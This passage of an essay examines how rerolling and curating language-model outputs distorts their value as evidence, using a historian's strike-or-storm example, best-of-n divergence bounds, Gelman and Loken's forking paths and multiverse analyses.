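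janus describes *Language Ex Machina*, an essay that a base model generated and janus curated, in much the same way. Its content, janus told a reader, is "very much due to me", although janus wrote almost none of the words, and most of its ideas are janus's own or too close to them to be an accident. The essay is therefore decent evidence of what janus thinks. janus reports that several people found it profound. Another reader objected to its fake links and a fake quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman, and said that it gave no reason to believe anything else in it. Both reactions are reasonable, since janus chose continuations for their ideas and did not require the quotations to be genuine.

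### A model that is usually right

Now suppose the model is informative, so that 70% of its continuations are strike paragraphs if a strike closed the harbour, and 30% are if a storm did. A historian who draws once and gets a strike paragraph has evidence for the strike with a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, or about 2.3. Odds of 3:2 on the strike become 7:2, so the historian's confidence should rise from 60% to about 78%.

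If the historian instead rerolls without limit and doesn't count the draws, the kept paragraph is no longer evidence of a strike. The search is certain to end with a strike paragraph whether there was a strike or a storm, so the ratio is 1/1. The search takes longer if there was a storm, 3.3 draws on average instead of 1.4, but a historian who isn't counting can't use that difference.

When a curator rerolls until they get the continuation they want and never counts the draws, the argument against rerolling does not need its first premise, that the model is indifferent. A better model would not help. If 99% of its continuations gave the true cause and 1% gave the cause a historian wrongly suspected, the historian would need a hundred draws on average but would still get the paragraph they wanted.

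The count brings the evidence back. If the first strike paragraph comes at draw n, the historian has seen one strike paragraph, which multiplies the odds on a strike by 7/3, and n − 1 storm paragraphs, each of which multiplies them by 3/7. Altogether the ratio is

(7/3) × (3/7)ⁿ⁻¹ = (7/3)²⁻ⁿ.

| First strike paragraph | Chance if a strike closed the harbour | Chance if a storm did | Likelihood ratio for the strike |
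| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw 1 | 70% | 30% | 2.33 |
| Draw 2 | 21% | 21% | 1 |
| Draw 3 | 6.3% | 14.7% | 0.43 |
| Draw 4 | 1.9% | 10.3% | 0.18 |
| Draw 5 | 0.6% | 7.2% | 0.08 |
| Later | 0.2% | 16.8% | 0.01 |

At the second draw, one paragraph supports the strike and one counts against it, so they cancel. By the fifth, the ratio is 27/343, or about 13 to 1 against the strike. A historian who was 60% sure the strike happened, and who keeps the fifth paragraph, which says it did, should now be about 11% sure.

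Even a rough memory of the count is very useful. A historian who remembers only that the first draft was a storm paragraph has a ratio of 3/7, and one who remembers only that it took more than five tries can use the bottom row of the table, which gives 69 to 1 against.

No number of rerolls is safe for every model and every question. The break-even point here is the second draw only because this model is equally reliable about strikes and storms. Suppose another model mentions a strike in 30% of its continuations if there was one and in 10% if there wasn't. Each strike paragraph then multiplies the odds of a strike by 3, while each paragraph without one lowers them only slightly, by a factor of 7/9, because such paragraphs are common either way. If the first strike paragraph comes on the fifth draw, the draws together still slightly favour a strike (a combined factor of 1.1), but if it comes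 on the sixth, they count slightly against one (0.85).

Rejecting drafts destroys evidence when the rejections depend on what the drafts say about the harbour. If the historian instead rejects paragraphs for clumsy prose, and clumsy prose is as common in strike paragraphs as in storm paragraphs, the first well-written one still has a ratio of 7/3 however many drafts came before it. A curator who rejects whatever feels wrong may find it hard to tell whether they are reacting to the prose or to what the draft says about the harbour.

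### Curators who give up

Real curators sometimes give up, so the text they keep provides some evidence. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) objects to Yudkowsky that making a convincing case takes work, and that a clever arguer with ordinary resources cannot do it for many false claims. A convincing case is therefore somewhat more likely to exist for a true claim than for a false one, even if the arguer chose the conclusion in advance.

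For rerolling, the size of this effect depends on the historian's patience. Suppose they stop after m draws if no strike paragraph has appeared, and remember only whether they succeeded. The ratio for a success is

(1 − 0.3ᵐ) / (1 − 0.7ᵐ).

With a limit of one draw, the likelihood ratio is the expected 7/3. It falls to 1.8 with a limit of two, 1.2 with five and 1.03 with ten. So dkl9 is right that the kept paragraph is weak evidence, but ten draws take so little effort that the evidence will often be too weak to be worth considering. Failure would be far more informative. Someone who gives up after five storm paragraphs has evidence of 69 to 1 against the strike, provided they treat the failure as a result and don't reword the prompt and start again.

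### Six kept paragraphs

The error gets much larger when a curator combines the scores of several kept texts. Suppose that on each of six evenings the historian rerolls the same prompt until a strike paragraph appears, and scores the kept paragraph at 7/3, as if it had been the only draft. Multiplying the six scores gives (7/3)⁶, or about 161 to 1 in favour of the strike.

The historian is sure to pass 100 to 1 in favour of the strike on the sixth evening, whatever closed the harbour. If a storm closed it, the historian needs 20 draws on average to collect six strike paragraphs. A typical record of 20 draws has six strike paragraphs and fourteen storm paragraphs, and the ratio for all twenty is (7/3)⁻⁸, or about 880 to 1 against the strike. The second historian, using the same model and method, would reach 161 to 1 in favour of the storm.

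If the claim is false, a historian who instead scores every draft, including the unwelcome ones, and keeps drawing in the hope of reaching 100 to 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever getting there, by the 1/k bound. The exact chance is (3/7)⁶, or about 0.6%, because strike paragraphs have to get six ahead of storm paragraphs and have a 3/7 chance of ever gaining each step of that lead. Leaving out the rejected drafts raises the chance of being misled from 0.6% to 100%.

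The bound does not protect against this, just as it did not protect the audience that saw only Savage's red balls. Given how the historian got it, each kept paragraph has a ratio of 1, and so do six of them together.

### Repeated draws from one model

All these calculations treat each draw as independent evidence with its own 70% chance of being right, but draws from a single model are not independent in this way. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Rerolling is a little better than that because the outputs vary, but they still come from the same model.

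Training has fixed the model's probabilities for the prompt before the historian starts drawing continuations. The real cause of the harbour's closure can have influenced those probabilities only through the text in the training data. *Cyborgism* describes each prompt as defining a distribution of text, and Loom as a way of exploring that distribution through a sparse sample. With more draws, the historian learns more about the distribution, but nothing more about the harbour once it is clear which cause is most probable under the model.

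Suppose that, on questions like this one, the model always leans heavily one way, with 90% of its continuations giving one cause and 10% the other. Suppose also that it leans towards the true cause three times out of four. A single draw then gives the true cause with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

just as before, so the first strike paragraph still has a ratio of 7/3. The difference appears when the historian draws again and gets another.

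| Strike paragraphs in a row, with no rerolls | Ratio if the draws were separate witnesses | Ratio if they share the model's lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 2.99 |
| 6 | 161 | 3.00 |

The right-hand column cannot go above 3. A million draws would leave the historian in no doubt that the model leans towards a strike, but that lean is only three times as likely if there was a strike (75%) as if there wasn't (25%). In Savage's example, every ball helped because the question was about the urn itself, whereas the historian is drawing from a model to answer a question about a harbour.

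The same ceiling applies to evidence against the strike. A first strike paragraph at the fifth draw counts about 3 to 1 against it, not 13 to 1. A record of six strike paragraphs and fourteen storm paragraphs also counts about 3 to 1 against it, compared with 880 to 1 when each draw was treated as separate evidence. The earlier figures are therefore upper limits on the evidence that counting the draws can provide. A search with no count and no limit has a ratio of 1 under either assumption.

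These numbers are invented. On a real question, a model's preference for one answer could be much stronger evidence than 3 to 1, or no evidence at all. But with any model, further draws eventually stop adding evidence, often after a handful. To learn more, the historian needs a different source, such as the harbour master's log.

### Counting selection in bits

Someone who curates a long tree makes many more choices about the text than someone who keeps one strike paragraph, and those choices can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of eight equally likely options takes three bits. A curator who picks one of eight continuations at each of 20 branch points contributes up to 60 bits. They read 160 passages, but their path is one of 8²⁰, or about a billion billion, possible paths.

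*Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, applies this accounting to an AI-generated illustration. Gwern chose the best of four images in each of five to ten rounds. Each choice contributed under two bits, so together they contributed less than 20. The prompt was about 40 characters long and added less than 20 more, since English is so predictable that each character may carry less than half a bit. With his other settings and edits, the total came to under 65 bits, compared with fewer than 10 for someone who types two words and takes the first image.

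If typing adds half a bit per character, 60 bits of selection, enough to pick one path from about a billion billion, is equivalent to typing about 120 characters, or a longish sentence. This helps explain janus's observation that a curator can control any feature of a text but only so many at once, because each feature uses up some of the bits. Getting a strike paragraph takes one bit if the model produces one half the time, and 3.3 bits if it produces one 10% of the time. The curator can use the remaining bits to select the date, the names and the prose.

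Gwern calls all these figures upper bounds, because many choices are predictable. If seven of the eight continuations are gibberish, anyone would have picked the eighth, so the choice shows little about the curator. The choice may also add little if the eight continuations are nearly identical, as those from an assistant often are.

A count along the finished branch can be too low in another way. Suppose a curator gets a good story after four bits of choice, explores hundreds of alternatives to try to improve it, and then returns to the first version. The count is still four bits, which is a fair measure of how readily the model produced the story, but a measure of how hard the curator searched would also have to include the abandoned branches.

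### The best-of-n formula

Machine learning researchers have studied a tidier version of the same procedure, called best-of-n. It draws n continuations, gives each a score and keeps the one with the highest. The formula usually quoted for its effect is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by ranking all the drafts a model could produce by how much the curator likes them, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that an ordinary draft is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n drafts falls below a point u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Keeping the best therefore multiplies the chance of a draft at u by nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the drafts the curator keeps gives the formula.

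This average is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of the kept texts from the model's unselected ones. It is zero if selection makes no difference, and it grows as the kept texts become less like the model's ordinary output. The logarithm is natural, so dividing the result by 0.693 converts it to bits. The divergence is 1.74 bits for the best of eight, not three, and about 35 bits for 20 branch points, not 60.

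The difference arises because, about a third of the time, none of the eight drafts comes from the top eighth of what the model can produce. A curator who rerolls until a draft falls in the top eighth gets the full three bits, with eight draws on average. janus's satisficing threshold works like this, so it moves the text further than best-of-n does for the same average number of drafts.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers have used it as the exact value. The bound is close to the true divergence when every possible draft is improbable, so drafts rarely repeat, and it can be far too high when they do repeat. Their simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The best of n is the better output with probability 1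 − 1/2ⁿ, and the true divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

If only the cause a paragraph gives matters, that example also describes the first historian using the model that splits evenly. The best of five is a strike paragraph 96.9% of the time, and the divergence is 0.8 bits, below the formula's upper bound of 1.17.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n drafts beats a fresh draft from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, when both are judged by the score used to pick the best. A curator who checks the best of eight paragraphs by comparing it with a new one should therefore expect it to win up to eight times in nine, whether or not what it says is true.

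A small divergence is good for model developers because it means that selection has largely preserved what the model could already do. It shouldn't reassure the historian, because the formula limits only how far selection can move the text from the model's usual output, and the curator can still be very wrong about the world. For example, one bit of selection is enough to determine whether the paragraph gives a strike or a storm as the cause.

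### The best of eighteen

In these examples the curator at least glances at each draft before rejecting it. When Thomas Basbøll, a writing coach, produced an essay with GPT-3 in July 2022, most of the drafts disappeared before he or anyone else could read them.

After Basbøll posted an essay made with the model, Andrew Gelman commented that he should publish the prompts and completions in full, so that readers could tell his contributions from the model's. Basbøll did so for a second essay, in *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?* (Basbøll, 2022). He typed a title and the sentence "Matthew Walker is a prominent sleep researcher", let the model continue, tidied the result, added another key sentence and submitted the whole text again, until he had five paragraphs. He puts his own words in bold and lists his settings, including "Best of: 18".

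With that setting, according to OpenAI's documentation, the server generates the requested number of completions and returns the one with the highest log probability per token, which is roughly the most predictable one overall. So at each step the server discarded 17 drafts and showed Basbøll one. He put the cost at about 25 cents a step, compared with 4 cents with the setting at 1, and about $4 for the whole experiment. That would pay for about 16 requests and nearly 290 drafts, about 270 of them unread.

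This kind of discarding doesn't favour the curator's opinions, because the score doesn't depend on what Basbøll thinks of Walker. But it changes what the kept draft shows about the model, since running the same prompt once without the setting is a different procedure and may produce worse or merely odder text. In a comment on the post, Gwern called best-of "brilliant" for reasoning and maths problems, which have one right answer, but doubted that it was helping with an essay that could go in many directions.

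Choosing the most predictable draft did not make the essay accurate. After Basbøll typed that Walker's work had recently met with serious criticism, the model named a critic, Rosalind Doris, and cited a 2018 paper by her in *Science*. Basbøll could find no sign that she existed, and he judged the references "largely fictional, albeit strangely plausible". When he later asked the model for a summary and conclusion, it wrote that Walker's claims seemed exaggerated, based on the evidence in the essay. That evidence was the made-up criticism that Basbøll's sentence had prompted. In a follow-up post, *The Automatic C* (2022), he wrote that GPT-3 was getting mainly Cs, even with his coaching.

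Basbøll also rerolled by hand. He reports in the post that he didn't like the first concluding paragraph, so he tried again with more writing of his own, and that he needed a few tries to get a plausible list of references. He prints the failed conclusion but not the failed lists. The post is an unusually open record of how someone made a text with a model, but it leaves out more than nine-tenths of what the model generated.

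A reader who gets only the finished text has to guess how much selection went into it. For example, a reader might see a strike paragraph from the model that is right 70% of the time, and think it equally likely that the historian kept the first draft or rerolled without limit until one appeared. The probability of seeing a strike paragraph is then (0.7 + 1)/2 if there was a strike and (0.3 + 1)/2 if there was a storm, a ratio of 1.3 in favor of the strike. A note marking the paragraph as the first draft would raise the ratio to 2.3, while a note marking it as the fifth would make it evidence for the storm.

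In the post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an early GPT-3 user with the pseudonym skybrian warned that people who retry until they get a good reply, and then share only the interesting transcripts, produce the same "file drawer" bias as scientists who leave dull results unpublished. Skybrian wrote that keeping the entire distribution of replies would be better science but less fun. One commenter had begun noting how many rerolls went into each passage, describing the other outputs and including some failures, but suspected that this was not enough, because reading that only 30% of completions were correct doesn't have the same effect as reading the other 70%.

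These users usually wanted to know what GPT-3 could do, and a kept continuation is evidence of that. One correct answer to a new puzzle shows that the model can produce one, however many draws it took. Estimating how reliably it can do so requires the number of draws. If the first good answer comes at draw n, the best-fitting success rate is 1/n, so a success at the first draw suggests a much more reliable model than one at the fortieth, even if the two answers are identical.

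### Closer to selective reporting than to optional stopping

The historian who stops at the first paragraph about a strike and forgets the earlier ones combines optional stopping with selective reporting. We can calculate which of the two makes the result misleading.

If the model is right 70% of the time, as before, and its draws are independent, one strike paragraph and four storm paragraphs give a likelihood ratio of 27/343 for strike over storm. The ratio is the same whether the historian planned five draws or stopped at the fifth because they liked it, just as the plan made no difference to the ratio for the 12 coin tosses.

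Suppose a historian plans five draws, makes all five, and keeps a strike paragraph if there is one. The number of draws is fixed in advance, so there is no optional stopping. Yet the kept paragraph has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and a historian who scores it at 7/3 and repeats the exercise will soon be very sure there was a strike, whether or not there was one. Best-of-n works the same way. Rerolling as people usually do it is closer to selective reporting than to optional stopping, because discarding drafts misleads even when the number of draws is fixed, and optional stopping does little harm when the curator keeps all the drafts.

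In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky returned to the clever arguer, who is now legally required to say only true things but can leave things out. A blue stamp on a box really does make a diamond more likely, so the arguer mentions it. The kept strike paragraph is also genuine, since the model did produce it. The buyer knows that the arguer wants to make a sale, but the historian is both arguer and buyer, and may not have noticed making a case for the paragraph. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* page adds that such evidence can still be useful if considered with care. For the historian, that means taking account of the rule that produced the paragraph and, if there is a count, the number of continuations generated.

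Selection may be harmless for a Bayesian who takes all the drafts into account. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a conclusion about some quantity should be the same whether the analyst chose that quantity in advance or because it stood out in the data. His reason was that a Bayesian's probabilities already take all the data into account. Senn (2008) calls this analysis "penetrating but also rather disturbing", since other statisticians generally accept that such selection affects what can be inferred afterwards. Dawid's reasoning applies to a historian who weighs all five drafts before copying out the best-written paragraph about the strike, but not to one who remembers only that paragraph. Dawid had treated missing results as a separate problem in *Likelihood and Bayesian Inference from Selectively Reported Data* (1977), written with James Dickey.

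In Loom, the rejected continuations stay in the tree unless the curator deletes them. The historian who got a paragraph about a strike on the fifth attempt can still count the four paragraphs about a storm in the neighboring branches.

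## Choices that depend on what was seen: the garden of forking paths

A historian who accepts the first paragraph from an informative model has real evidence and has rejected no drafts, but may have decided what the paragraph was evidence for only after reading it. A very different paragraph might have led the historian to the same conclusion. Gelman and Loken (2013) explained in *The garden of forking paths* that scientists can make this mistake even when they analyse their data only once.

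### Four ways to run a test

Write y for a researcher's data and T for the test the researcher runs on them. Most tests involve choices, such as which participants to exclude and which groups to compare, and Gelman and Loken use φ (the Greek letter phi) for these choices. They distinguish four procedures:

| Procedure | In symbols | What the researcher does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed test | T(y) | Runs the only test available |
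| Choice in advance | T(y; φ) | Picks one of several possible tests before seeing the data |
| Forking paths | T(y; φ(y)) | Runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data |
| Fishing | T(y; φbest(y)) | Runs many tests and reports the best result |

Gelman and Loken claim that researchers usually follow forking paths. Researchers who hear this often think they are being accused of fishing. They reply, truthfully, that they ran only one test, as if that meant they had chosen it in advance. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because the words suggest a deliberate search. Researchers who know they did not search may therefore wrongly think their p-values are sound.

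Gelman and Loken's main illustration is an imaginary study of politics and mathematics. The researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths test when the questions are about health care, and Republicans to do better when they are about the military. A pattern found only among men would fit the theory, because men may be more ideological, but so would one found only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. An effect in the health-care questions alone would fit too, since health care is more topical. The researcher must also decide who counts as a Democrat on a seven-point scale, and what to do with independents. Whatever the data look like, one sensible test seems to follow from the theory, and the researcher runs only that one.

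A researcher who runs only one test can still have a false-positive rate above 5% if the choice of test depends on the data. Suppose there is no real effect and the study has equal numbers of men and women. The researcher sees which group shows the bigger difference and tests only that group. The result is significant whenever either group's result would have been, which is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. Testing both groups and reporting the stronger result would give the same rate.

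The false positive rate rises because the choice of test depends on the result. Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, describes a fork as an if-then rule, such as "transform the scores if they are skewed". Three such rules give eight possible tests, which Rubin says raise the chance of a false positive to 33.66%. But this is the rate for someone who runs eight independent tests and reports any significant result (1 − 0.95⁸). A researcher who transforms skewed scores regardless of the effect on the result runs only one test, and the rate may stay close to 5%.

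The name comes from a 1941 story by Jorge Luis Borges about a novel in which every possible outcome of an event occurs and leads to further branchings. But a researcher sees only one path through the garden, and Gelman and Loken write that "whatever route you take seems predetermined". *Borges and AI* (Bottou and Schölkopf, 2023) uses the same story to describe language models, since each new word rules out some continuations and opens up others. Gelman and Loken instead use the forks to describe what a person would have done with the data.

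One of Gelman and Loken's real examples is a study by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. In reply to criticism, Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But the hypothesis left open whether a result for pink alone would count and which days to compare. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile. A similar study by another team, published in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Either choice can look obvious to a researcher who has already seen the data. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016), a post on Mayo's blog, adds that a hypothesis stated in advance can even lead researchers to construct their data to fit it.

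### Forks in curation

Rerolling until a continuation feels right resembles fishing, because the curator makes several attempts and keeps the best. But someone who fishes runs many tests on the same data, while the curator applies the same feeling to many drafts. The historian could make the choice in advance by writing down the prompt, the number of draws and what would count as support for a strike before running the model. The closest thing to a fixed test would be to ask for one word, "strike" or "storm", and take the first answer.

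A curator who keeps the first continuation can still follow forking paths by settling any of the following after reading it:

- **What counts as agreement.** A paragraph about low wages might seem to support the strike, though the historian had not thought about wages before reading it.
- **Where to branch.** If a paragraph starts with dockers walking out and ends with a storm, the historian may keep the first half because the second seems to wander off. Had the storm come first, the same historian might have kept the whole paragraph and treated the storm as scene-setting.
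- **How to edit the prompt.** After a storm paragraph, the historian might add that the harbour company had been cutting wages, which is true and relevant, before generating the next passage. After a strike paragraph, this addition might not have seemed necessary.

People who judge model outputs change their standards as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift" and reports that engaging with outputs helped software developers revise their criteria, which they did rapidly. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes similar changes among experts and lay users. The second paper leaves open how much people's preferences really changed and how much they were reacting to the particular outputs in front of them.

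Criteria drift can be an improvement. Teachers often revise a marking scheme after seeing which mistakes are common, and can then re-mark the earlier essays. The historian who accepts the first paragraph has no others to re-mark, so they may never notice that they would have judged a different paragraph by a different standard.

### Three paragraphs and one verdict

Suppose the first historian, who is 60% sure that a strike closed the harbour, runs the prompt once and intends to keep whatever comes. The model can produce three kinds of paragraph:

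| First paragraph | Chance if there was a strike | Chance if there was a storm | Likelihood ratio for the strike | How the historian would read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dockers walk out over pay | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | The model confirms the strike |
| A storm wrecks the quay, and repairs take months | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | The dockers must have refused to do the repairs |
| Trade falls and the company cuts wages | 30% | 30% | 1 | This explains why the dockers went on strike |

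Each reading is plausible on its own, but if the historian gives every paragraph a ratio of 2.5, they will end up 79% sure of the strike whatever the model writes. They should be 79% sure only after the paragraph about the walkout, 37.5% sure after the one about the storm, and still 60% sure after the one about wages.

These three correct probabilities average 60% when each is weighted by how likely the historian should think its paragraph is, as the rule behind Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's theorem requires. A historian who knows they will end up 79% sure whichever paragraph the model writes has no reason to run it.

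The storm paragraph could be evidence for a strike if the company blamed the weather to hide the dispute and the newspapers in the model's training data repeated its story. But the three paragraphs cannot all support a strike, so at least one of the others, perhaps the one about the walkout, would then have to count against it.

### Whether choices nobody made can matter

Suppose the model writes about the walkout. The correct ratio for that paragraph is 2.5, so the historian is right to be 79% sure. The historian never saw a storm paragraph, so it seems odd to object that they would have misread one.

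Gelman and Loken argue that published papers that rely on p-values are open to criticism for what the researchers would have done with different data, because a p-value depends on how they would have analysed outcomes that did not happen. They admit that this criticism may seem unfair.

Gelman and Loken doubt researchers who claim they would have run the same analysis on any data but did not register it beforehand, when others in the same field made different choices. They have more sympathy for a researcher who admits that different data would have led to a different analysis but says "we found what we found". That researcher still has to give up the p-value and treat the result as one piece of evidence among others.

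Gelman and Loken's example is Daryl Bem's 2011 experiment on extrasensory perception, in which students guessed where on a screen an erotic picture would later appear. They were right 53.1% of the time. Under a prior that treats every possible success rate as equally likely, this result gives a probability of more than 99% that the true rate is above 50%. But earlier attempts to demonstrate such abilities had not been very successful, so that prior was far too generous. Gelman and Loken add that a Bayesian must use all the data, including comparisons the researcher did not highlight. Bem's students, for instance, did no better than chance with non-erotic pictures.

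Rubin's objection is more radical. In the 2017 paper he accepted that forking paths raise the error rate if that rate refers to a long run of repeated studies. But he argued that they do no harm in Bayesian statistics or in the approach of Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who popularised significance tests, because in both only the tests someone actually ran matter. In a summary of the paper, Rubin compared worrying about forking paths to making a choice in this universe and having to account for other choices in alternative universes.

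In *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, Rubin (2024) argues that even the long-run error rate usually stays the same. He ties the rate to the claim the researcher reports. If the claim is only about men, the relevant long run consists of studies that always test men, and the rate is 5%. The 9.75% rate applies to a different claim, that there is an effect in at least one of the two groups. In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, Rubin (2026) compares this to drug testing. If officials test 20 athletes and report only the one positive result, that choice does not make that athlete's test less accurate. Mayo takes the opposite view in a passage that Rubin quotes. In line with her idea of severity, she holds that a search that often turns up something impressive by chance has done little to rule out chance.

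Rubin is right about the athletes, because each test concerns a different person. But twenty paragraphs about one harbour are more like twenty samples from the same athlete, and a laboratory that reported only the positive one would mislead its readers. Rubin accepts that selective reporting can lead to what he calls theoretical errors, which are wrong conclusions about the world drawn from correct statistics. In one of his examples, a researcher tests for a difference between men and women in several European countries and reports only the result for France. This may mislead readers about Europe, though not about France. The historian has the same problem if they want to know about the harbour but have only a paragraph they picked.

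When the historian draws only once, a Bayesian treats the paragraph and the verdict as separate pieces of evidence. The paragraph about the walkout has a ratio of 2.5, however the historian would have read the others. The verdict that "the model supports a strike" has a ratio of 1, because the historian would have reached it from any of the three paragraphs. A friend who hears only the verdict therefore learns nothing about the harbour, and would have to read the paragraph to get the same evidence as the historian.

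In practice, the historian has no table of likelihood ratios and must judge how strongly a paragraph supports the strike. If they would have given the same answer for the storm paragraph, their judgement is like a bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms, which is right about someone who weighs 70 kilograms but gives that person no reason to trust it. What the historian would have done therefore shows whether their judgement can be trusted, even though it doesn't change how strongly the paragraph supports the strike.

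Researchers should still pay attention to surprises, which can lead to analyses no one would have planned. In a comment on Gelman's blog post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, a statistician recalls finding that results from tumour samples depended heavily on the day of the biopsy. The laboratory processed Friday's tumours on Monday, and the extra time in the freezer had affected them.

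Gelman and Loken say that many of their own most important hypotheses came from looking at data. Where new data are easy to get, they recommend testing such a hypothesis in a second experiment whose analysis is fixed in advance. Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl did this after finding a large effect in a study of perception and political attitudes. They estimated that the second experiment had a better than 99% chance of a significant result if the effect was as large as it first appeared, but its p-value was 0.59.

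### Showing all the paths

A researcher can run every reasonable analysis and report all the results instead of choosing one. Steegen, Gelman and colleagues (2016) call this a multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency*. They tried it on a study that reported that fertility affected religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012 in the first of two samples).

The original researchers had made several choices that could reasonably have been different. Steegen and colleagues found five ways to define the fertile days, two ways to estimate the date of the next period, three ways to classify relationships, and two rules for excluding participants, one with three options and the other with two. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 120 remain after removing the inconsistent ones. Only seven of the 120 analyses gave a significant result, so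 the reported finding depended heavily on choices that a reader of the original paper might not have noticed.

*Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, notes that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. It can be just as hard to decide which choices belong in the multiverse. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, describes two teams that analysed the same data on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team concluded that any association was small, while the other found a substantial negative one for girls' use of social media. Rohrer and colleagues think the method works better for criticising a study than for settling a question. They also warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most common result is the likeliest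 to be true. That assumption can be wrong because the analyses may not be equally good and often share the same data.

A curator could do something similar by showing a whole Loom tree. But the branches show only that the model's answers vary, not which assumptions make them differ. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that arranges answers by the decisions behind them. A user who asks "Should we fear death?" might first choose whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else, then see which answers follow and go back to try the other option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the decisions and answers, checks them and fixes any faults. It produces an average of 60 decisions and 140 answers for a philosophical question.

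Ye and colleagues tested the tool on 15 students, five each in philosophy, AI alignment and poetry. The philosophy students wrote an essay after talking to ChatGPT, then used the tool and revised the essay. One reversed their answer, another only added some open questions, and a third stayed 100% confident that people should fear death but found a new reason for it. Four of the five poetry students learned something new about poetry, according to MIT's web page about the project, *navigating the conceptual multiverse*. But one philosophy student found the tool "overwhelming", and another worried about "losing the plot".

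Because everyone used the tool second, some of the changes may have come from spending longer on the question. The study also did not measure whether the students' conclusions became more accurate. Still, the tool could help the historian see that the storm paragraph supports a strike only if the dockers refused to do the repairs, and then check for evidence that they refused.

A simpler proposal, called opinion fuzzing, is to ask several models a question, vary the wording and the viewpoint each is asked to adopt, and study the full range of answers. The historian could use one prompt that mentions the wage cuts, another that mentions the weather and a third that mentions neither. If a model blames a strike only when the prompt mentions wages, the historian will know that the answer depends on their own wording. Agreement across the prompts and models would be more reassuring, but the models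 may have learned about the closure from the same mistaken newspaper report.

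## Whether the model is an indifferent source

The argument against rerolling assumes that the model is indifferent. This could mean that the model has no stake in the answer, that it gives each view equal probability, or that it supports a view equally often whether the view is true or false. A model can have any one of these properties without the other two, and the argument requires only the third.

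As far as anyone can tell, a base model has no stake in the trivia questions it answers. But it gives Paris a far higher probability than Rome as the capital of France, and it would not do so if Rome were the capital, because its training text would have been different.

A model can give two views equal probability even if it was built to serve one side. Suppose a harbour company trains a model to protect its reputation when explaining why the harbour closed. If a storm closed the harbour, the model always says so. If a strike did, too many people remember the strike for the model to always deny it, so it blames the strike in half its continuations and the storm in the other half. The two explanations are then equally probable, but the output still depends on what happened. The model blames a strike only if there was one, so a single paragraph blaming the strike would prove that it took place.

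If the company instead trains the model to blame the storm 95% of the time regardless of what happened, the model's answers don't depend on the truth, but the model is neither disinterested nor even-handed.

### Stakes and slants

*Cyborgism* argues that base models have no stake in how a text continues. It says that an agent has preferences that push its thinking in a consistent direction, and that a base model has none. The model learned to predict existing texts, and its predictions could not change how they continued. The post concludes that the model "will never deliberately 'steer' the trajectory" by predicting less accurately. It concedes in a footnote that a model may lose some accuracy on the next token by working on later tokens, since training also improves its predictions of those.

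This is a plausible account of how base models learn, but it only addresses whether the model has a stake in the answer. A model that predicts newspapers well will reproduce their slant. If the harbour company's press office supplied most of the surviving reports, an indifferent base model would still produce text that blames the weather.

Kosch and Feger (2025) argue in *Prompt-Hacking* that no model is neutral. They write that p-hacking misuses "inherently neutral techniques", whereas language models are "not impartial by design", because their design and training shape what they produce. A significance test has a known false-positive rate, so a critic can calculate how much twenty attempts would raise it, but nobody knows beforehand how often a model will give a particular answer, such as one that blames a strike.

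But a partial model can still satisfy the premise, as the company's second model does. *Cyborgism* and Kosch and Feger can both be right, but neither shows whether a model's answers depend on the truth.

Models rarely give every option equal probability, even when a user asks them to. In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, for a random male name 100 times and got Marcus every time. Given a longer prompt to imagine all the female names in history as a "flat, uniform distribution" and pick one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked Amara 105 times out of 105, though presumably neither model had a stake in which name it picked.

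*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared base models with assistants from the same three families. It measured the share of probability that would have to move for the outputs to match the requested distribution. On average, that share was 0.15 to 0.34 larger for the assistants, but the base models also failed whenever the request involved five options.

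### Whether the answers depend on the truth

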